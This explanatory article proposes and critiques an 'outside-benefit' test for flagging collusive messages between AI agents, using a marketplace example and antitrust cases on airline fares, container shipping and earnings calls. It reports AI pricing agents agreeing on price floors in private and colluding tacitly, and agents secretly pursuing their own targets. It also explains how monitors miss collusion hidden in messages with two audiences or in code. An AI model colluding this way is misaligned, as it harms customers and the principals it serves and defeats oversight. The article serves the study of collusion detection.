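# Flagging messages between AI agents that benefit no one outside the conversation

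## What does it mean for a message between AI agents to benefit no one outside the conversation?

The outside-benefit test is a rule for monitoring what AI agents write to one another. An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that acts and sends messages on someone's behalf. It might set a firm's prices, buy its supplies or answer its customers. When the agents of different firms deal with each other, most of what they write is ordinary business, but some of it could be collusion, which is coordination against the interests of the people the agents work for or of other people their conduct affects. Under the test, a monitor (a person or, more likely, another AI system) reads the messages and flags any that are of no use to the people they are supposedly for.

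Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use this test on AI agents, or to have measured how well it works. Its parts come from economics and competition law. Since the 1990s, competition authorities have looked at whether a firm's announcements help its customers or only its rivals. Airlines' advance notices of fares were an early case.

### Three agents on a marketplace

Suppose a dentist needs twelve waiting-room chairs this week and sends an agent to an online marketplace to buy them. Two furniture firms, Ash and Birch, sell such chairs there, and each has an agent that quotes prices and answers questions. The three agents share one message thread.

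The dentist, Ash and Birch are the principals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines a principal as the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Third parties are people whom the agents' conduct affects but who have no agent in the conversation, such as everyone else who will shop for chairs on the marketplace next month. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar distinction. A model acts on behalf of its principals and follows their instructions, but it should only weigh the interests of third parties.

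The last term is the nominal audience, the people a message is supposedly for. In a thread about selling chairs to a dentist, the nominal audience is the dentist. We call it "nominal" because the sender may really be writing for someone else.

Now take three messages that Ash's agent might post in the thread.

| Message | Use to the dentist | Use to Birch | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can deliver all twelve on Thursday." | She can plan around the date, or buy elsewhere | Birch learns what delivery time it has to beat | Pass |
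| "Thanks, noted." | None | None | Flag |
| "If others hold at $90 next quarter, so will we." | None: she is buying this week, and the remark binds nobody | Birch learns that it can keep its price up without losing sales to Ash | Flag |

The delivery date passes the test even though Birch can use it too, because the test depends only on whether the dentist benefits. The remark about next quarter is the kind of message the test is meant to flag. Flagging the thank-you is an obvious mistake, but it follows from the rule as stated.

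### Why a useless message might be a sign of collusion

The sender of a message usually has a reason for sending it. If the message does nothing for the people it is supposedly for, the sender presumably sent it for someone else.

In *Collusion in Plain Sight*, the economist Harrington makes a version of this argument about firms. Apart from legally required announcements and slips of the tongue, he writes, a firm makes an announcement to influence somebody whose behaviour could affect its performance. The main candidates are customers, suppliers, the capital market (analysts, lenders and investors) and competitors. Informing customers helps them choose, and informing investors lowers the firm's cost of borrowing, so announcements meant for these audiences are generally no cause for concern. The concern is acute when the intended audience is the firm's competitors.

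The outside-benefit test works by ruling out the readers on this list. The chair thread has no suppliers or investors, so once the dentist is ruled out, the remark about next quarter could only have been meant for Birch. This inference can fail if the list is incomplete. If Ash's manager reads the thread every evening, or the marketplace's operator uses it to settle disputes, then some messages that are useless to the dentist are useful to a reader missing from the monitor's list.

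Even with a complete list, the inference has two gaps. The first is that a message may have no purpose at all. Harrington can set aside slips of the tongue because executives choose their public words with some care. It's much less clear that one can do this with language models, which have picked up courtesies, repetitions and filler from human writing. Those habits are enough to explain a message like "Thanks, noted" without a hidden reader.

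The other gap is that a message may serve two audiences. Harrington describes a 2004 earnings call by Valassis, one of two American suppliers of the discount booklets inserted in newspapers. Both firms had charged $6 per page per thousand booklets in 2001, but a price war had pushed the price below $5. The chief executive told analysts on the call that Valassis would return to $6 and stop trying to increase its market share. This was useful to investors and also to the only competitor, News America, which was presumably listening. A monitor that checked whether the announcement served its nominal audience would have passed it. Harrington also points out that speaking in public gives a company cover, since it suggests that the message is meant for someone other than competitors.

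Ash's agent could do the same by putting the delivery date and the remark about next quarter into one message. Or it could argue that the remark alone helps the dentist, because she now knows that chairs aren't about to get cheaper and may as well buy today. That argument is weak, but not absurd, since she needs the chairs this week anyway. It would be fairly good if the buyer could wait until next quarter. The test therefore flags harmless messages that have no purpose and misses collusion in messages with two audiences.

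### How the test differs from banning topics or watching prices

Competition law universally prohibits competitors from privately sharing the prices they intend to charge, as Harrington notes in *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices* (2022). In *AI and collusion* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warns firms not to share "competitively sensitive" information with rivals, whether directly or through pricing software. Information is sensitive if it reduces competitive uncertainty in the market and could influence other businesses' competitive strategy.

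Rules of this sort are about content, and in particular about what a rival could do with it. The outside-benefit test is about what the customer could do with it, and the two can come apart. Suppose Ash's agent tells the thread that chairs will cost ten dollars less from Monday. This reduces Birch's uncertainty and could well change its strategy, so a monitor with a strict content rule would object. But a buyer who can wait until Monday saves money, so the message passes the outside-benefit test. Conversely, an agent might write something that touches on no forbidden topic, such as an odd remark about the weather. A content rule has nothing to say against it, while the outside-benefit test flags it, because weather is no help in buying a chair. (Whether the remark is a code or just chatter is another matter.)

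Outcome checks look at what happened in the market rather than at the messages. In a working paper on detecting cartels, Duso, Harrington and colleagues write that earlier researchers all assumed a secret agreement and proposed screens to find its traces in data. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces watch for synchronised price moves among supposedly independent sellers and suspend the agents involved.

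They give an example similar to the one above, in which several sellers tell their agents to maximise profit. Each agent sees that competitors match any price cut and often follow a price rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level. This is tacit collusion, which agents reach by watching and reacting to one another's actions. Since the agents send no messages, there is nothing to apply the outside-benefit test to.

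Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an example from pricing games with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. One of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This was true but of no use to shoppers. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

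Price checks can in principle catch both versions, but only after prices have moved and customers are already paying them. Prices can also rise together for innocent reasons, such as more expensive timber. A monitor that reads messages could act on the remark about next quarter before that quarter begins.

The closest published method to the outside-benefit test uses both messages and behaviour. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, rewords a message while keeping its meaning and measures how much this changes the action of its intended recipient, the partner. For comparison, the method makes the same measurement on an uninvolved agent in the partner's position. If only the partner reacts to the new wording, the original wording probably carried a code. The method compares how two listeners react and does not measure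 whether anyone benefits. When a seller in the experiment announced its plans in plain words, the gap between partner and outsider stayed around zero, as the method predicts. Ash's remark about next quarter is also in plain words, so the method would not flag it.

### Collusion against customers and collusion against principals

If Ash and Birch keep chairs at $90 when competition would have brought the price down to $75, they gain at the expense of the dentist and everyone else who buys chairs. Reid and colleagues note that price collusion differs from most failures of AI agents because the organisation that deploys the agent typically benefits, while consumers bear the cost. Ash therefore has little reason to look for collusion by its own agent. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared rules of the marketplace have to require the monitoring.

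The remark about next quarter benefits Ash's owners, who are outside the conversation because only the agents are in it. A monitor that literally flagged messages that "benefit no one outside the conversation" would therefore miss a clear case of a price cartel. The test has to be whether a message benefits its nominal audience. The sellers' gain doesn't count, because the thread is supposed to serve customers, not raise the sellers' margins at their expense.

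Agents can also collude against the people they work for. Suppose Ash has one agent that writes its listings and another that checks them for errors, and the two start approving each other's work without reading it. Their messages are nominally for Ash, but a message amounting to "pass mine and I'll pass yours" is useless to it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies a broadly similar situation. A group of agents discusses a decision in public for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. Some of the agents secretly work toward their own target. If there are two or more colluders, they share a private channel that neither the monitor nor the other agents can see.

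Here the principal is the victim, so it has every reason to monitor its agents, and it can usually read their logs. It is harder to say which messages are useful to it. When two agents divide up a job, their messages give the principal nothing to read or act on, but the job gets done sooner, and a sensible version of the test has to count that as a benefit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the general difficulty of telling helpful cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem and lists it as an open problem.

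### Three measures of a monitor

Recall is the share of collusive cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are collusive. A case can be a single message, a conversation or a whole market.

Recall, false-alarm rate and precision can differ widely, as Denamganaï's experiment shows. An ordinary AI monitor read every seller's messages in 50 simulated markets, 40 of them collusive by design, and judged whether each market contained collusion. It flagged 35 of the 40 collusive markets, a recall of about 88%, and nine of the ten others, a false-alarm rate of 90%. Its precision was therefore about 80% (35 of 44 flags), no better than if it had flagged all 50 markets. If only one market in a hundred were collusive, only about one in a hundred flags from a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm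 rate would be correct.

All three figures depend on how someone decided which cases were collusive. In the ten supposedly harmless markets, nobody had told the agents to collude, but the sellers still talked openly about price floors, so some of the monitor's nine false alarms were arguably correct. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* raises the related question of whether to count every attempt at collusion or only those where all the colluders end up voting for their target. In that paper, an agent that is told to collude and refuses counts as harmless, even if its whole message is about the plan.

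## How have competition authorities told a message to customers from a message to rivals?

In December 1992 the US government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a clearing house for air fares that the airlines jointly owned. It alleged that the airlines had used ATP's database to negotiate higher fares with one another, through notices that looked like information for travellers. To show that the notices were really meant for rivals, the government argued in large part that they did travellers little good.

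This account of what the airlines did is the government's, and no court tested it at trial because all the defendants settled. United and USAir settled on the day the complaint was filed, and the other six airlines and ATP followed in March 1994. American's lawyer wrote that the company had "vigorously denied" the allegations and was settling partly to avoid the expense of litigating.

### How the airlines floated a fare rise

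The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes how the database worked. At least once every weekday, each airline sent its fare changes to ATP, which passed them on to the other airlines and to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used. An airline could attach up to two footnotes to a fare. A footnote could hold a first ticket date, the future day a fare was supposed to go on sale, or a last ticket date, the day a current fare was supposed to end. Each footnote had a short label, such as "A" or "32", called a footnote designator.

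A traveller who learns from a ticket date that a cheap fare ends on Friday can buy it on Thursday. But the dates didn't bind the airlines, which often moved dates and withdrew fares before their dates arrived.

According to the government, an airline that wanted to raise fares on a group of routes would file the higher fares with a first ticket date about two weeks away and put last ticket dates on its existing lower fares. It would give all the new fares the same designator so that rivals could see which ones belonged together. Nobody could buy the new fares yet, so the airline would lose no passengers to cheaper rivals.

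The rivals replied in the same database. An airline that liked the proposal filed the same fares with the same first ticket date. One that wanted a smaller rise, or a rise on other routes, filed that instead. Each airline tended to want high fares on routes to and from its own hubs, so it might also accept a rise at a rival's hub in return for one at its own.

If some airlines still disagreed as the date approached, the others postponed it. A Continental employee quoted in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) said the new fare levels "can be delayed again and again" until every carrier cooperated. Once all the significant competitors had filed the same fares for the same day, the new fares replaced the old ones.

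The government said it had identified more than fifty agreements, covering hundreds of pairs of cities. One of these agreements affected 400 markets. The government's economic expert examined 29 of them and estimated that travellers there had overpaid by at least $11 million. Investigators put the total for 1988 to 1992 at up to $1.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994).

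### American and Delta in Dallas

The airlines could use the same tools to get rid of discounts. In April 1989 American was selling discounted tickets on a few of its daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, both American hubs. Delta had weak demand on the route and offered the discount on all its flights. The Department of Justice describes three filings that American made in response.

| American's filing | What a traveller could get from it | What Delta could learn from it, on the government's reading |
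|---|---|---|
| The discount on all its Dallas–Chicago flights, with a last ticket date a few days away | A cheap seat, if she bought quickly | American did not want the discount to continue on all flights |
| The discount on two Dallas–Chicago flights only, with a first ticket date in the future | Notice of a narrower discount | The limit that American wanted |
| The same fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same designator and last ticket date | A cheap seat on another route | American would withdraw the Atlanta discount if Delta limited the Chicago one |

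A pricing employee at Delta called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and filed new ones that covered two flights. American then removed the Atlanta discount before its last ticket date. The government took this to show that the date was a message to Delta and not to travellers. For many travellers, the price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

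Customers who bought a cheap ticket to Atlanta that week benefited from these filings. The shared designator, which tied the Atlanta fares to the Chicago ones, was no use to them. The result of the outside-benefit test therefore depends on how finely a monitor divides the message. A monitor that judged the Atlanta filing as a whole would have passed it, while one that judged each part separately could have flagged the designator. The last ticket date is harder to judge, because the best evidence against it was that American ignored it, and by then Delta had already given in.

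### What travellers got from the ticket dates

If the ticket dates were meant for travellers, we would expect them to be fairly reliable. The Department of Justice reported that they were inaccurate 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases the fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13 percent the airline withdrew it early. A traveller who relied on the dates would often have hurried to buy for no reason, or might have waited and found the fare gone.

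None of the airlines had a consistent policy on how much notice to give. They might give two weeks, a day or none. The government argued that the length of notice depended on how long the airlines needed to agree with each other, not on how much warning travellers needed.

Travel agents would also have struggled to interpret the notices. Their reservation systems showed one route at a time, usually for a specific flight on a given day, and did not show designators. The airlines had programs that sorted all the filings into daily reports, which let them follow a proposal across many routes. A speech on the website of the Federal Trade Commission, the other US agency that enforces competition law, describes the features the airlines used as "largely unavailable or valueless to ticket buyers".

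"Unavailable" is easier to establish than "valueless". Travellers can't benefit from a label that neither they nor their travel agents can see. But if the dates were wrong 54 percent of the time, they were right 46 percent of the time, and a traveller who knew nothing else might sensibly book early because of them.

The government didn't really deny this. It wrote that ticket dates gave "little benefit to consumers", and that the coordination they made possible did consumers far more harm. This weighs benefit against harm, whereas the outside-benefit test, taken literally, flags only messages with no benefit to anyone outside the conversation. A literal monitor would have passed many of the ticket dates. To catch them, it would have to ignore benefits below some threshold, which somebody would have to set.

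### Turning the idea into rules

The two settlements were decrees, which are court orders the parties have agreed to. The court entered the first in November 1993 and the second, with similar terms for the airlines, in August 1994. Both decrees banned first ticket dates outright, so every fare in the database had to be on sale already.

Several other bans covered signals that were almost certainly meant for rivals. An airline could no longer use a designator that pointed to an empty footnote, or two designators for footnotes with the same contents. The Department of Justice reasoned that such designators served only to link fares or to draw competitors' attention to them. Fare codes could convey only the class of fare and its terms, so an airline could not put a rival's initials in one.

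The decrees also banned any fare "intended solely to communicate" an airline's plans. In the government's example, an airline files a higher fare while still selling an otherwise identical ticket for less. No rational customer would buy the more expensive ticket, so the filing can only be a message. Although the ban refers to intent, a monitor could check for such a fare, as it could for an empty footnote, without knowing what the airline intended.

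Last ticket dates got more lenient treatment, because a real sale does have to end at some point. An airline could publish one for a promotional fare if it also advertised the date in general media or by mass mailing, in a way designed to reach "a meaningful number of potential consumers" who were likely to buy. It then had to keep a record of the advertisement for three years. This is a clever rule. Nobody has to work out how much a date is worth to travellers, because an airline that only wants to talk to its rivals has little reason to pay for newspaper space. (There was an exception for airlines that matched another airline's sale, which could copy its end date without advertising.)

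The decrees also allowed some statements that were of little use to customers. An airline could still say publicly that it expected fares to rise because its costs had risen, provided it gave no effective dates and no amounts for particular routes. The government allowed this because such a vague statement was also of little use to rivals.

The decrees left a large gap for fares that people could actually buy. In January 1994 American's lawyer sent the government a list of hypothetical practices and asked which ones the first decree prohibited. In one, an airline raises its fares by 10 percent on a Friday. A rival raises its own by 5 percent on Saturday, and on Sunday both withdraw their increases. The next Friday the first airline raises its fares by 5 percent, the rival matches it, and the new fares stay. The Department of Justice confirmed that the decree did not prohibit this, even if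 it became a regular pattern. The higher fares were on sale for at least a day, and the airline risked losing customers in that time.

In another of the lawyer's examples, one airline offers a $101 fare on a route important to a rival. The rival matches it and offers $101 on a route important to the first airline. A day later the rival withdraws both fares, and the first airline then withdraws its own. American and Delta did nearly the same thing, but they also used footnotes. The government allowed the conduct in this example too, although it conceded that there "may be some communication inherent in these fares".

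The government therefore based its final distinction partly on whether a message could lose the airline money. A weekend fare rise can, unlike a message in a footnote, even though it is no more useful to travellers than a ticket date.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004) lists a government petition from August 2004 to hold American in contempt, and a settlement filed that September. Government lawyers returned to the subject during the trial over JetBlue's plan to buy Spirit Airlines. According to Air Freight News, they objected to "flashing", in which an airline posts a price change on the shared system and quickly cancels it. Fewer customers can buy a fare that is on sale only briefly, so it comes closer to being only a message to rivals.

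### Fourteen shipping lines

Unlike the airlines' obscure footnotes, the announcements in the European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) were easy to find, on company websites and in the press. Between 2009 and 2015, fourteen container lines, among them Maersk and MSC, regularly announced "general rate increases" on the routes from East Asia to Northern Europe and the Mediterranean. The announcements gave only the route, the intended date and the amount of the increase, typically several hundred dollars per twenty-foot container.

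The announcements came in rounds, between seven and twelve a year. One line would announce an increase, usually three to five weeks before it took effect, and over the following days and weeks others would announce similar increases for the same or nearly the same date. Some lines later postponed or changed theirs, possibly to match the others. None of the fourteen lines announced a decrease in all those years, although prices were generally low and often falling.

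The round of autumn 2012 looked like this. Every increase was for 1 November.

| Announced | Line and increase per container |
|---|---|
| 26 September | OOCL $525, UASC $505 |
| 27 September | CSCL $525, ZIM $500 |
| 28 September | Coscon $550, Hapag-Lloyd $500 |
| 29 September | MSC $500 |
| 1 October | NYK $550 |
| 2 October | Evergreen $525, HMM $500, Maersk $500 |
| 10 October | CMA CGM $500 |
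| 12 October | Hanjin $500 |
| 25 October | MOL $500 |

A table like this doesn't prove an agreement, because firms with similar costs that read each other's websites might produce something like it on their own. When one customer alleged that the lines had agreed on price changes, the European Commission answered that it had found no evidence of an agreement. The Commission worried instead that a line could propose an increase, wait to see whether the others joined in, and cancel it if they didn't, without losing a customer.

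The lines replied that announcements were an efficient way to reach customers, especially new ones. The Commission's preliminary view was that they were of little value to customers, and its reasons did not depend on what the lines intended. A new customer who read that rates were going up by $500 still didn't know what the rate would be, so she couldn't compare lines. News of a price rise was also unlikely to attract her. She couldn't plan around the increase either, because the lines were free to revise it and might do so depending on how their rivals reacted.

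The point about comparing prices is weaker for existing customers, because someone who already pays $1,000 and hears about a $500 increase can work out the new price. The settlement seems to allow for this, since it let the lines keep sending such notices to customers with a rate agreement in force on the route. The same message can therefore be useful to some customers but not others, so a monitor would have to know which customer it is for.

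The lines denied wrongdoing but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding for three years from December 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The lines would stop announcing price increases without the total price. They didn't have to publish prices, but a line that chose to do so had to give the five main components, which make up about 90 percent of the total, and state which services and what period the price covered. It could publish a price no more than 31 days before it took effect. Customers start booking in significant numbers around then, and an earlier announcement might inform competitors but be of no use to customers.

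Published prices also became binding, but only as maximum prices, so a line could always charge less. A maximum price lets customers know the most they might have to pay, but it gives firms that are trying to keep prices up no assurance that their rivals won't charge less.

A shippers' association agreed that the new announcements would be more useful but doubted that they would prevent coordination. It pointed out that the industry's published prices were far higher than the prices customers paid. If so, a line could publish a complete and binding price that met every requirement, and customers would still learn very little from it. The Commission answered that most of the lines didn't publish full prices and were unlikely to start doing so in order to coordinate, and that well-informed customers would make collusion difficult. In the first part of this answer, the Commission was in effect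 predicting that the lines would mostly stop announcing prices, which may have been true of these fourteen lines but isn't a general solution.

### The rule in European guidance

European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices", meaning coordination between firms that falls short of an agreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain when a public announcement might be part of a concerted practice. Their example of a harmless announcement is a petrol station that displays its current prices on a sign. Rival stations can read the sign too, but it helps drivers choose where to fill up.

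Under the guidelines, announcements about the future raise more concern. Customers can use an announcement that a firm has decided to change its prices on a date in the near future. If the firm only talks about its intentions, it makes no commitment to customers, but competitors may learn about its strategy. Such statements "generally do not create benefits for consumers" and may make collusion easier, particularly if they are specific. The Dutch competition authority had earlier made a similar distinction for mobile phone operators. Harrington recounts that the operators' senior managers committed not to make public statements about future prices that would leave consumers worse off until their company had made its decision and put it in writing.

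One passage in the guidelines comes very close to the outside-benefit test. It describes a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry, in which firms continuously publish information that has "no apparent benefit for consumers", such as their research costs or the cost of meeting environmental requirements. Such firms "may be engaged in restricting competition", depending on all the facts of the case. A lack of apparent benefit to consumers is therefore a reason to investigate but is not conclusive, and the guidelines mention it together with a market structure in which collusion would be fairly easy.

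Private messages get stricter treatment. If a firm discloses sensitive information to a competitor in a chat message, in an email or through a shared pricing tool, the guidelines presume that the competitor will use the information, unless that competitor publicly distances itself or reports the contact to the authorities. This presumption comes before any question of whether customers benefited. Customer benefit matters most when customers are at least supposed to be reading, as the dentist is in the thread with Ash's and Birch's agents. If the two sellers' agents had used a private channel, a remark about holding prices would have looked bad enough without the customer-benefit test.

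The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note for a June meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, restates the rule and cites the container decision. Suppliers' announcements about future prices or capacity may help customers, but they are less likely to help, and more likely to serve collusion, if the plans may never materialise or don't commit the supplier. Firms may say publicly that an input has become more expensive, but not how they intend to respond. The note adds that EU officials are investigating exchanges through earnings calls and press releases that reveal commercial strategy.

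### When the audience is investors

The test is hard to apply to earnings calls because investors have a legitimate interest in almost everything about a company, including its prices. When the coupon-booklet publisher Valassis announced its return to $6 a page on the 2004 call, the outline of the plan was clearly useful to investors. The Federal Trade Commission's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006) focuses on the details of the plan.

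Valassis said it would quote customers of its only rival, News America, at least $6 a page and $3.90 a half page from 26 July. It would honour its four outstanding bids to those customers only until 1 August. Where a customer split its business between the two firms, Valassis would charge whatever it took to keep its usual share, and $6 a page for anything beyond that. It wanted "concrete evidence" of News America's response in "short order", or the price war would resume.

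The Federal Trade Commission said that Valassis had never before given the securities community this type of information, and that analysts "had no need for the information and did not report it". No one could point the agency to another company that had disclosed its future pricing in such detail. The agency concluded that Valassis would not have given these details unless it expected News America to be listening. A monitor that judged the call as a whole would probably have passed it, but one that checked each sentence would have had good reason to flag the passage about the four bids.

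These too were allegations in a settled case, and the agency had no evidence that News America accepted the offer. It also acknowledged that companies have good reasons to talk to investors and that enforcement could discourage them. The settlement therefore exempted anything that securities law requires a company to disclose.

The test is harder to apply to the earnings call described in the Federal Trade Commission's *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2010). In February 2008 the chairman of U-Haul, the truck rental firm, opened the call by mentioning its efforts "to show price leadership". When asked for more detail about prices in the industry, he said that U-Haul had raised its rates and that its competitor Budget had not followed. He said U-Haul would wait a while longer and then drop its rates again. He added that Budget did not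 have to match U-Haul's rates exactly, and that a difference of 3 to 5 percent was acceptable.

Budget could make good use of that last figure, but someone on the call had asked about prices, so it's hard to argue that the answer was useless to whoever asked. The agency also had evidence that U-Haul managers had been contacting Budget privately since 2006. One of them reported to his superiors that he had encouraged several Budget locations in Tampa to raise their rates, "And they did." Even so, the agency accused U-Haul only of inviting collusion and did not allege an agreement.

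### Signs that recur

Four signs of low benefit recur in these cases. The airline notices had all four, the container announcements three and the Valassis call two.

| Sign | Airline fare notices | Container rate increases | Valassis call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Ticket dates were wrong 54 percent of the time | Lines sometimes postponed or changed increases | Absent: securities law forbids misleading investors |
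| Non-binding | Airlines had no duty to keep to a date | Lines could cancel at no cost | The plan depended on News America's response |
| Incomplete | Some designators pointed to empty footnotes | The increase came without the full price | Absent: the details were unusually full |
| Unseen or unused by the audience | Travel agents could not see designators | Absent: anyone could read the announcements | Analysts did not report the details |

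Valassis gave analysts more information than they had any use for, whereas the container lines gave their customers too little to act on. In both cases, the content of the message did not match what its audience needed. The Federal Trade Commission suggested that the rules against misleading investors may have made Valassis's offer more credible to News America than a private one would have been. A monitor that checked only for vague or unreliable statements would have missed Valassis's offer.

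The signs also differ in what information a monitor needs to check them. It can often tell from the message alone that a message is non-binding or incomplete. To tell whether an audience can see the message, it needs to know who has access to it. To judge reliability, it needs a record of what the sender did afterwards, which it won't have for an agent it is meeting for the first time. The 54 percent figure for the airlines, for example, came from comparing many ticket dates with what happened to the fares.

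Ash's remark about holding at $90 next quarter is non-binding and no use to the dentist, but so is "we may have more colours in the spring", which nobody would find suspicious. The authorities could tell such cases apart because they had evidence beyond the lack of benefit: Delta's internal comment about retaliation, the email from Tampa, and years of announcements that were all price increases.

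## Why have courts often declined to infer collusion from such messages?

The airlines in the fare-database case, the container lines, Valassis and U-Haul all settled with the authorities, so no court had to rule on whether a message of little use to its audience shows collusion. Judges who have ruled on this question have generally treated the lack of benefit as evidence that needs support, such as a meeting between the firms or testimony about why a firm spoke. Defendants have tended to win when customers or investors had a use for the message.

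### What a court needs besides the message

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Firms can agree without saying so, for instance if one proposes a price rise in public and another accepts by raising its own price. But it is legal for a firm to watch its competitors and match their prices on its own initiative, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

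The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained the reason in *In re Coordinated Pretrial Proceedings in Petroleum Products Antitrust Litigation* (1990). Although the judges did not think matching a competitor's prices was desirable, they reasoned that if it were enough to prove a conspiracy, any firm that followed a competitor's price rise would risk treble damages, which are three times what its customers lost. A plaintiff therefore needs parallel prices and some further evidence, which lawyers call a plus factor.

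In European Union law a concerted practice is enough, but the firms must still have coordinated in some way. The European Court of Justice held in the Wood Pulp judgment (*A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities*, 1993) that firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do. Parallel behaviour proves coordination only if coordination is "the only plausible explanation" for it. The European Union's note of June 2026 still cites this test, but adds that an authority can also rely on several pieces of indirect evidence if they are objective and consistent.

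Under either system, the firm's defence is much stronger if a customer wanted the message, because the firm then had a reason to send it that has nothing to do with competitors.

### Buyers who asked for the announcements

The kind of wood pulp in the European case makes up 50 to 75 percent of the cost of high-quality paper. In the 1970s more than fifty firms sold it in the European Community. Weeks or days before each quarter, they told customers and agents what prices they wanted, and the trade press generally printed those prices. Different producers often announced identical prices at nearly the same time. In 1984 the European Commission found that forty producers and three trade associations had coordinated their prices, and it fined 36 of them.

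The Commission had some telexes about contacts between producers, but the judges set them aside because the Commission could not tie them to particular firms and periods. The remaining evidence was the announcements, their timing and the identical prices.

The court appointed its own experts to study the market. They reported that the paper manufacturers had themselves demanded the announcements after the Second World War. Manufacturers wanted to know as early as possible what pulp might cost so that they could set their own prices. They didn't want to be stuck with a high price if the market weakened, so the announced price was only a ceiling and they could negotiate a lower one. (The container lines accepted a similar rule in 2016.)

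The experts could also explain the timing. Buyers dealt with several producers at once and told each what the others were asking, hoping for a better offer. Some agents worked for several producers. News of a price therefore spread through the market within days, if not hours. As for the identical prices, a producer that cut its price expected the others to follow, while one that raised its price alone expected to lose customers, so prices tended to stay the same. Producers outside the alleged cartel also supplied about 40 percent of the pulp, which would have made a cartel hard to run. The court annulled the finding that the producers had generally coordinated their announced prices.

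The outside-benefit test would have passed these announcements too, but it would also have passed those of a group of American producers whom the court did find to have coordinated. A paper manufacturer could use that group's announcements to plan just as well as anyone else's. The rules of the producers' export association revealed the coordination. They required members to meet to fix "recommended prices" unanimously and then announce those prices to customers. A member could still charge a different price, but it had to notify the group's manager first.

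The Commission had argued that the announcements were illegal in themselves because they let producers see each other's future prices. The European Court of Justice answered that they did not lessen any producer's uncertainty, because a producer announcing its price could not be sure what its competitors would do. This part of the judgment is harder to accept, since the reasoning holds for the first producer to announce but much less so for the tenth.

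The Commission has since taken a tougher line. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) describes the container case as "a significant departure" from Wood Pulp. Monckton is a set of barristers that included counsel for one of the container lines. The case was settled, so the departure was not tested in court.

### Notices that began before there were competitors

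The US Federal Trade Commission lost a comparable case in 1984. Ethyl and Du Pont were the two largest of four American makers of lead additives for petrol. Their contracts promised customers thirty days' notice of a price rise, and they often gave a few days more. The agency said the extra notice and two other practices helped keep prices uniformly high. It did not allege an agreement, but relied on the broader ban on "unfair methods of competition" in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

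A federal appeals court threw out the agency's order. The judges held that if there was no agreement, even a tacit one, the agency had to show at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as evidence that the firm had an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason for what it did. The lack of such a reason is close to what the outside-benefit test is meant to detect. The judges wrote that the agency's argument might have had some merit if the firms had been unable to give one.

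The firms could give a business reason for announcing price rises in advance. Ethyl had introduced advance notice before 1948, when it was the only producer and had no competitors to signal to. The notices helped refineries plan their purchases, and some customers could order extra at the old price before a rise took effect. Competitors also learned little from the notices that they wouldn't have learned anyway, because a refinery that heard about a price rise would immediately call the other producers. When Du Pont announced several rises in 1977 and 1978, Ethyl responded with smaller ones and used them to win business, which one would not expect from a member of a cartel.

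A legitimate business reason doesn't have to benefit customers. The court accepted tradition as part of the reason for another of the practices, quoting prices with delivery included. A monitor using this standard would be more lenient than the outside-benefit test. It could probably let Ash's agent say "Thanks, noted" to the dentist, since courtesy is an ordinary reason for sending a message.

### Press releases that only competitors needed

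Arizona, California, Oregon and Washington had a stronger case when they sued the major oil companies in the 1970s. Most petrol stations were franchises that had to buy from a single company. The company charged them a list price minus a discount, which it could withdraw. Between 1968 and 1972, average pump prices in four western cities repeatedly fell for three to eleven weeks, then returned to roughly their old level within one to four weeks. The companies generally caused the sharp rises by withdrawing their discounts, and most announced such withdrawals in press releases.

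Hardly anyone besides competitors seems to have needed these press releases. Drivers cared about the price at the pump, not what the station had paid. The stations did care, but the companies notified each of them individually, and the stations couldn't buy from anyone else. The Ninth Circuit concluded that publication "served little purpose other than to facilitate interdependent or collusive price coordination".

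The companies' executives had more or less said so. When lawyers asked them under oath why they published the changes, nearly all said they wanted competitors to find out quickly and follow. One company, ARCO, had tried to raise prices in January 1970 without telling the trade press. According to an internal memo, the attempt failed because competitors thought ARCO's stations were merely overcharging. The memo recommended that the next attempt be "telegraphed to all news media as far as possible in advance".

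A company that raised prices alone could lose a lot of business. Standard Oil led three such rises and lost an average of over 19 percent of its sales volume within a week. A press release cost little, but the price rise it announced could be expensive, so a company about to raise prices had good reason to make sure its competitors noticed.

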